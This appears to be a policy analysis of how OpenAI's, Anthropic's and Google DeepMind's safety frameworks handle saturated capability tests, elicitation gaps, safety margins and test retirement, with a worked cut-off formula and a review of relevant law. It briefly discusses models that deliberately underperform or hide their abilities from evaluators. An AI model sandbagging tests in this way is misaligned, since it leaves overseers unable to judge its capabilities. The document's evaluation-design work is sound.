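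An argument of this kind requires an upper bound on the model's capability, and saturated tests can't provide one. METR (2026) ran into this problem in June when it gave Mythos 5, one of the main models in Anthropic's report, 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and still couldn't set an upper bound. METR wrote that it would need more hard tasks to set one by testing alone. It judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but it based this partly on earlier trends and a small amount of information from Anthropic. METR's tasks measured software and research skills rather than covert action, but an upper bound on covert action requires tests that are just as hard.

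METR later got much deeper access for a separate review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

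## Writing test ceilings and elicitation gaps into the framework

A framework could state in advance what a developer must do when a model reaches a test's ceiling, and how much margin to leave for abilities the tests failed to draw out. OpenAI's and Anthropic's current frameworks do neither. The people assessing each model have to decide both themselves, often while colleagues are waiting to release it.

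### What the frameworks commit developers to

OpenAI's commitments are in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025 and its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet its legal duties. Anthropic's are in version 3.4 of its policy.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| When a test saturates | No rule | No rule |
| Margin for poor elicitation | "Appropriate safety margins", with no figure | No figure, though it required a sixfold buffer until October 2024 |
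| Retesting | Before any release that might cross a new threshold | No fixed test interval, but a Risk Report every three to six months |
| Who can change the framework | Leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group; the board can reverse decisions | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy |
| What the developer publishes | The scope and results of testing and the reasons for release, with redactions | Evidence, reasoning and an overall view of risk, with a notice of each redaction |

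If a model scores below the cut-offs on OpenAI's automatic tests, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that it is neither High nor Critical and recommend no further action. If a model scores above them, the group can decide that it has reached the threshold or ask for deeper testing. Once every new model scores above the cut-offs, the tests no longer clear any of them, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to replace the tests.

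OpenAI promises safety margins, and its one example is that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out. That is a sensible response to uncertainty, but it doesn't specify how far a cut-off should be from the dangerous level. The 2025 framework is more specific about models that deliberately underperform, suggesting that OpenAI either find an elicitation method that overcomes the problem or use "a conservative upper bound" on the model's ability. The same approach would suit a model held back by poor tools or a small token budget.

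Anthropic's first policy set a numerical margin, requiring a sixfold buffer in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) between current models and a threshold. It also specified that testers should use 1% of compute for elicitation. Anthropic later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that some tests had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as asking the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk, but they show that a numerical margin is of little use if nobody can measure it. The company dropped both figures in October 2024, explaining that the science of evaluation was too immature to determine how large the buffer should be.

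Anthropic also lengthened the interval between full test rounds from three months to six, after finding that the shorter interval made teams test frequently rather than thoroughly. Its current policy schedules reports rather than test rounds, and requires a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model. This flexibility is riskier when progress is fast. At the rate METR measured in November, time horizons roughly triple in six months.

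For its most capable models, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update the report it prepares under European rules. It considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities "have not materially changed". But better supporting software can make an unchanged model more capable, so OpenAI would need to retest the model with the latest tools before using this exception. The Frontier Model Forum describes developers testing before they add safeguards, after they add them, and again close to release. Testing on that schedule catches changes during development, but not improvements that users discover after release.

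Google DeepMind built its framework around early warnings. In the first version, published in May 2024, the company aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In February 2025 it added an "alert threshold", a score meant to show that a model might reach a Critical Capability Level before the next round of tests. The company also said it might test more often or move the alert threshold if faster progress made its safety buffer inadequate. That spring, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert threshold for hacking, but Google DeepMind judged that it had not reached the capability level.

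### Changing a test without changing the policy

Most of the tests and cut-offs are not in a framework's text, so the rules on who can amend the framework matter less than they seem to. Anthropic's board must approve a change to the wording of a threshold, but not a change to the test that helps decide whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic removed prespecified tests from its policy in 2024 partly because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance.

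OpenAI's framework similarly doesn't name anyone who must approve a new indicative threshold. The Safety Advisory Group oversees the framework's design and use, but OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and chair, makes the final decisions, and can act without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and the board can reverse them, but they may never learn that a cut-off has changed.

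The publication rules leave a similar gap. OpenAI promises to publish a changelog within 30 days of a material update to its Governance Framework, but that promise doesn't cover a new cut-off on a single test. OpenAI has still published some cut-offs, including those for biology, and explained why it retired several tests. Anthropic's August Risk Report has a section on changes to its thresholds since the previous report. Either company could publish a similar record of changes to its tests and cut-offs with little effort.

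### A worked margin

A developer that wants to set a cut-off below the dangerous level has to estimate how much a model's tested ability could understate what attackers will have before the next test round. Two factors are growth in ability and the elicitation gap. On a scale of time horizons, where growth is roughly exponential, the calculation is

cut-off = *D* / (2^(*t*/*d*) × *e*)

Here *D* is the dangerous level, *t* is the time until the next round, *d* is the doubling time, and *e* is the factor by which better elicitation could raise the measured horizon.

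Suppose experts judge that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of full-time work. The developer tests every six months, and horizons double every 3.6 months, as in METR's latest estimate. Horizons therefore grow by a factor of 2^(6/3.6), or about 3.2, between tests. If better tools and a larger token budget could double the measured horizon, the cut-off should be about 6.3 times lower than the danger level, or about 25 hours. The 160 hours and the doubling from elicitation are invented for this example.

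| Change to the example | Cut-off |
|---|---|
| None | 25 hours |
| Test every three months | 45 hours |
| Allow two more months to build safeguards | 17 hours |
| Better elicitation could quadruple the horizon | 13 hours |
| Horizons double every 45 days | 5 hours |

The growth rate in the last row is the middle of AISI's range for its hacking tasks at high token limits. Using it instead of METR's lowers the cut-off fivefold, so a developer should state which trend it used and why. The developer should also avoid double-counting gains from better tools. If earlier models in the trend were tested with the best tools of their day, the growth rate already includes part of the future gain.

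The developer then has to convert 25 hours into a test score, and the result depends on the ceiling. Suppose success follows METR's curve with *β* = 1, and 10% of the tasks are impossible, so the highest possible score is 90%.

| Length of the tasks, in human working time | Score at the 25-hour cut-off | Score at the 160-hour danger level |
|---|---|---|
| 5 hours | 75% | 87% |
| 50 hours | 30% | 69% |

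On the short tasks, only 12 points separate a model that should trigger a warning from one that is already dangerous. With 60 tasks, the margin of error on a score of 75% is about 11 points either way. However cautious the developer makes its cut-off, it can barely tell from this test how far beyond the cut-off a model has gone. On the longer tasks, the gap is 39 points.

A framework could therefore require any test used to rule out a capability to have a cut-off that includes a stated margin, and a ceiling well above the expected score of a model at the dangerous level. The second requirement would disqualify many saturated tests before anyone ran them on a new model.

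### Early warnings and forecasts

A low cut-off produces more false alarms. In the example, a developer would act on a 25-hour model even though the danger begins at 160 hours, and if progress stalled, the model might never become dangerous. These false alarms are acceptable if a warning leads only to harder tests and work on safeguards, with access limits reserved for stronger evidence. OpenAI's framework already calls for work on safeguards to start when a model "appears likely" to cross a threshold, but it doesn't define "likely".

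The Frontier Model Forum notes that several frameworks use tiers for the same purpose, so that some protections apply well before risk becomes intolerable. Anthropic suggests in its policy that it may be sensible to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds for automated research, with less demanding safeguards.

A developer can also build the forecast into the threshold. Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers a doubling of progress that the company can "observe or expect". According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met this threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had written in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that the model itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

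A company that acts on a forecast can prepare before the dangerous model exists, without an unsaturated test of its current model. But it can then be unclear which duties apply. Anthropic requires outside review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a model that crosses the automated research threshold. The wording doesn't make clear whether this duty applies when the company has met the threshold but no released model has. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee Anthropic, can request a review either way. A clearer rule would state whether each duty depends on the forecast or on a particular model.

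### Words and numbers

Anthropic's main argument against prespecified tests is that they can miss emerging risks or be more cautious than the real danger warrants. A threshold described in words avoids this because it still applies after a test is saturated. If Anthropic had defined its automated research threshold as a score on the suite that Mythos Preview topped in April, it would have had to declare the threshold crossed or rewrite its policy.

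If a threshold is defined only in words, people can reinterpret it after seeing the results. OpenAI describes its cyber tiers in the Governance Framework as "measurable thresholds", but the tiers contain no numbers, and two of them largely repeat the definitions of High and Critical.

A threshold with a number in it can still be ambiguous. Anthropic's doubling could have meant twice as much progress or twice the productivity per researcher, and in April 2026 the company had to specify the former. Because progress compounds, doubling its rate squares the yearly gain. If computing power and better methods together normally increase effective compute ninefold each year, doubling the rate would increase it 81-fold. In July, Anthropic revised the definition again to exclude a case where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors slow it by as much. It admitted that the threshold had "proven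 difficult to operationalize".

The framework can define the danger in words, while a public annex lists the current tests, with a cut-off, a ceiling, a margin and a review date for each. Developers could then replace a test without redefining the danger, and outsiders could see when a developer had changed a cut-off. Developers would still need judgement to set the numbers, but they would have to set them before they knew the model's score.

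### Retiring a test and preparing its successor

The Frontier Model Forum recommends benchmarks that have low saturation, track broader ability and don't depend on the exact wording of the questions. It says developers typically write harder variants or find new tasks when a benchmark no longer distinguishes between models. This is good practice, but the Forum sets no deadline for replacing a saturated benchmark and gives no rule for models tested in the meantime.

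A rule for retiring tests could use the checks from earlier sections. A test would stop counting as evidence that a model lacks a capability when the test's cut-off is within the margin of error of its ceiling, or when testers find a leak that could change the result. It would stop counting as evidence that a model has the capability when models known to be below the threshold regularly pass. The test could still serve as an early screen for weaker models.

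Fixing the rule in advance would stop a developer from declaring a test saturated only after its new model had passed it. But a rigid rule could discard tests that are still useful near saturation, as OpenAI's revised MLE-Bench was. The rule should therefore trigger a written review and work on a successor, rather than automatic removal of the test.

Anthropic once had something close to a successor rule, a commitment to define the tests for its next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one. It dropped this in March 2025, arguing that dangerous capabilities don't arrive in neat groups and that the commitment added needless complexity. It promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards, but that promise appears only in the changelog of the current policy. The argument against grouping capabilities is sound, but it doesn't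 justify leaving any capability without its next test ready.

A developer can estimate when to start building a successor suite. Suppose the suite takes five months to build and the leading model's odds of success double every two months, slightly slower than on ExploitGym if that benchmark's ceiling is 65%. The developer wants the new suite ready before the leading model reaches 95% of the old suite's ceiling, or odds of 19 to 1. Five months earlier, the odds would be 19 / 2^2.5, or about 3.4 to 1, so the developer should start by the time the leading model reaches about 77% of the ceiling. If testers need another month to check the new tasks, the developer should start at about 70%.

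OpenAI's rules for Critical models are an example of a framework falling behind the models it covers. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to a model at that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI announced a rewrite on 18 August 2026, after it could no longer rule out Critical capability in Astra. Two weeks later, OpenAI designated Astra as Critical under the existing framework. It had to define Critical safeguards while deciding whether they were good enough.

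### Stronger safeguards by default

If a test saturates before its successor is ready, a framework can require the developer to treat the threshold as crossed. OpenAI has done this several times, but its Governance Framework says the company did so "out of an abundance of caution", so future leaders could stop without breaking an explicit promise.

A written default would shift the burden of saturation onto the developer. At present, a developer without a good test can argue that it has no firm evidence of danger and apply lighter safeguards. Under the default, it could relax safeguards only by producing a test that would probably reveal a dangerous model's ability even if the model tried to hide it. The developer would then benefit from building better tests, which are now only an expense.

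One objection is that no test can completely rule out a capability, so a default with no standard for ruling one out could leave every strong model permanently restricted. The framework would need to state how much confidence a rule-out requires, perhaps with one probability for monitoring and a higher one for access limits, as in the earlier cost comparison. It could also make the default expire after a fixed period unless the developer publishes new evidence or reasons for renewing it.

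### What the law requires

The European Union's code of practice comes closest to requiring a safety margin. Developers sign it voluntarily, but they can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. Signatories agree to define measurable risk tiers and to include a margin that allows for poor elicitation, later gains in capability and safeguards that fail. They must use state-of-the-art evaluations and match the elicitation that realistic attackers could achieve. A badly saturated test would be hard to defend under that standard, although the code doesn't specify when to retire a test or how large the margin must be.

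The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. OpenAI writes in its Governance Framework only that it "may solicit" outside input. The document is a public summary of the framework OpenAI keeps for European purposes, so regulators may see firmer commitments and actual figures, but the public can't check whether these exist.

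California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework that explains how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk, and to review it every year. If they change it materially, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. The law lets developers choose the tests, cut-offs and margins. Because it makes breaking a commitment riskier but doesn't require commitments to be precise, a cautious legal department has a reason to prefer vague terms such as "appropriate" to specific numbers.

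The legal definition of catastrophe is also much broader than OpenAI's own. The Governance Framework covers a single incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, far below the minimum in the Preparedness Framework. Yet its upper two cyber tiers use almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's High and Critical levels. A model just below High might still help cause a billion-dollar attack, so a cut-off with enough margin for the harms in the Preparedness Framework may leave too little for the smaller ones that the Governance Framework also covers.

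Lawmakers partly inherited these gaps from the companies' voluntary frameworks, which GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. The frameworks gave lawmakers a structure of thresholds and safeguards, but no agreed way to handle a test that no longer works.

### The dispute over discretion

Critics argue that when tests saturate and policies contain no numbers, developers end up judging themselves and can move a threshold when a model gets close to it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz calls flexibility the fundamental principle of Anthropic's rewritten policy and argues that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on. The original policy had committed Anthropic to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

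The timing of Anthropic's changes gives this criticism some force. In February 2026, the company said that ruling out its automated research threshold required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy. It then revised the threshold's definition in April and narrowed it in July. However, Anthropic published its reasons for each change, and in November it announced that it had met the narrower threshold anyway. That would be surprising if its only aim had been to avoid crossing the threshold.

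The developers reply that fixed numbers can mislead, and the evidence in earlier sections supports them. A binding cut-off on CVE-Bench would have given weight to a gap between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex that could easily have been chance. Keeping to a fixed deadline would also have given Anthropic worse evidence. It missed its promised three-month deadline for a round of tests by three days, and says the extra time let its teams improve their elicitation.

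The Forum also favours judgement. It recommends using the cumulative results of several evaluations to decide whether a model has crossed a cyber threshold, and says nobody yet knows exactly which combination is sufficient. This is a reason not to let one score decide the outcome, but it doesn't justify choosing the evidence after the results are in, or letting the people who want to release a model decide which tests still count.

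The independence of those people is also disputed at OpenAI. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July, and OpenAI's response that the team still exists. They may partly disagree about what counts as disbanding a team. Either way, the framework protects the Safety Advisory Group's role more clearly than it protects the staff who design and run the tests.

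A framework could limit a developer's discretion and still let it improve its tests. The developer could record its cut-offs and its rules for retiring tests before a round of testing, and give a copy to an outside reviewer if publishing them would help attackers. It could still depart from them, but it would have to give its reasons and report the result under both the old and new rules. Someone outside the product team would have to approve the change. If a model crossed the old cut-off but not the new one, the old one would apply until that person had reviewed the evidence.
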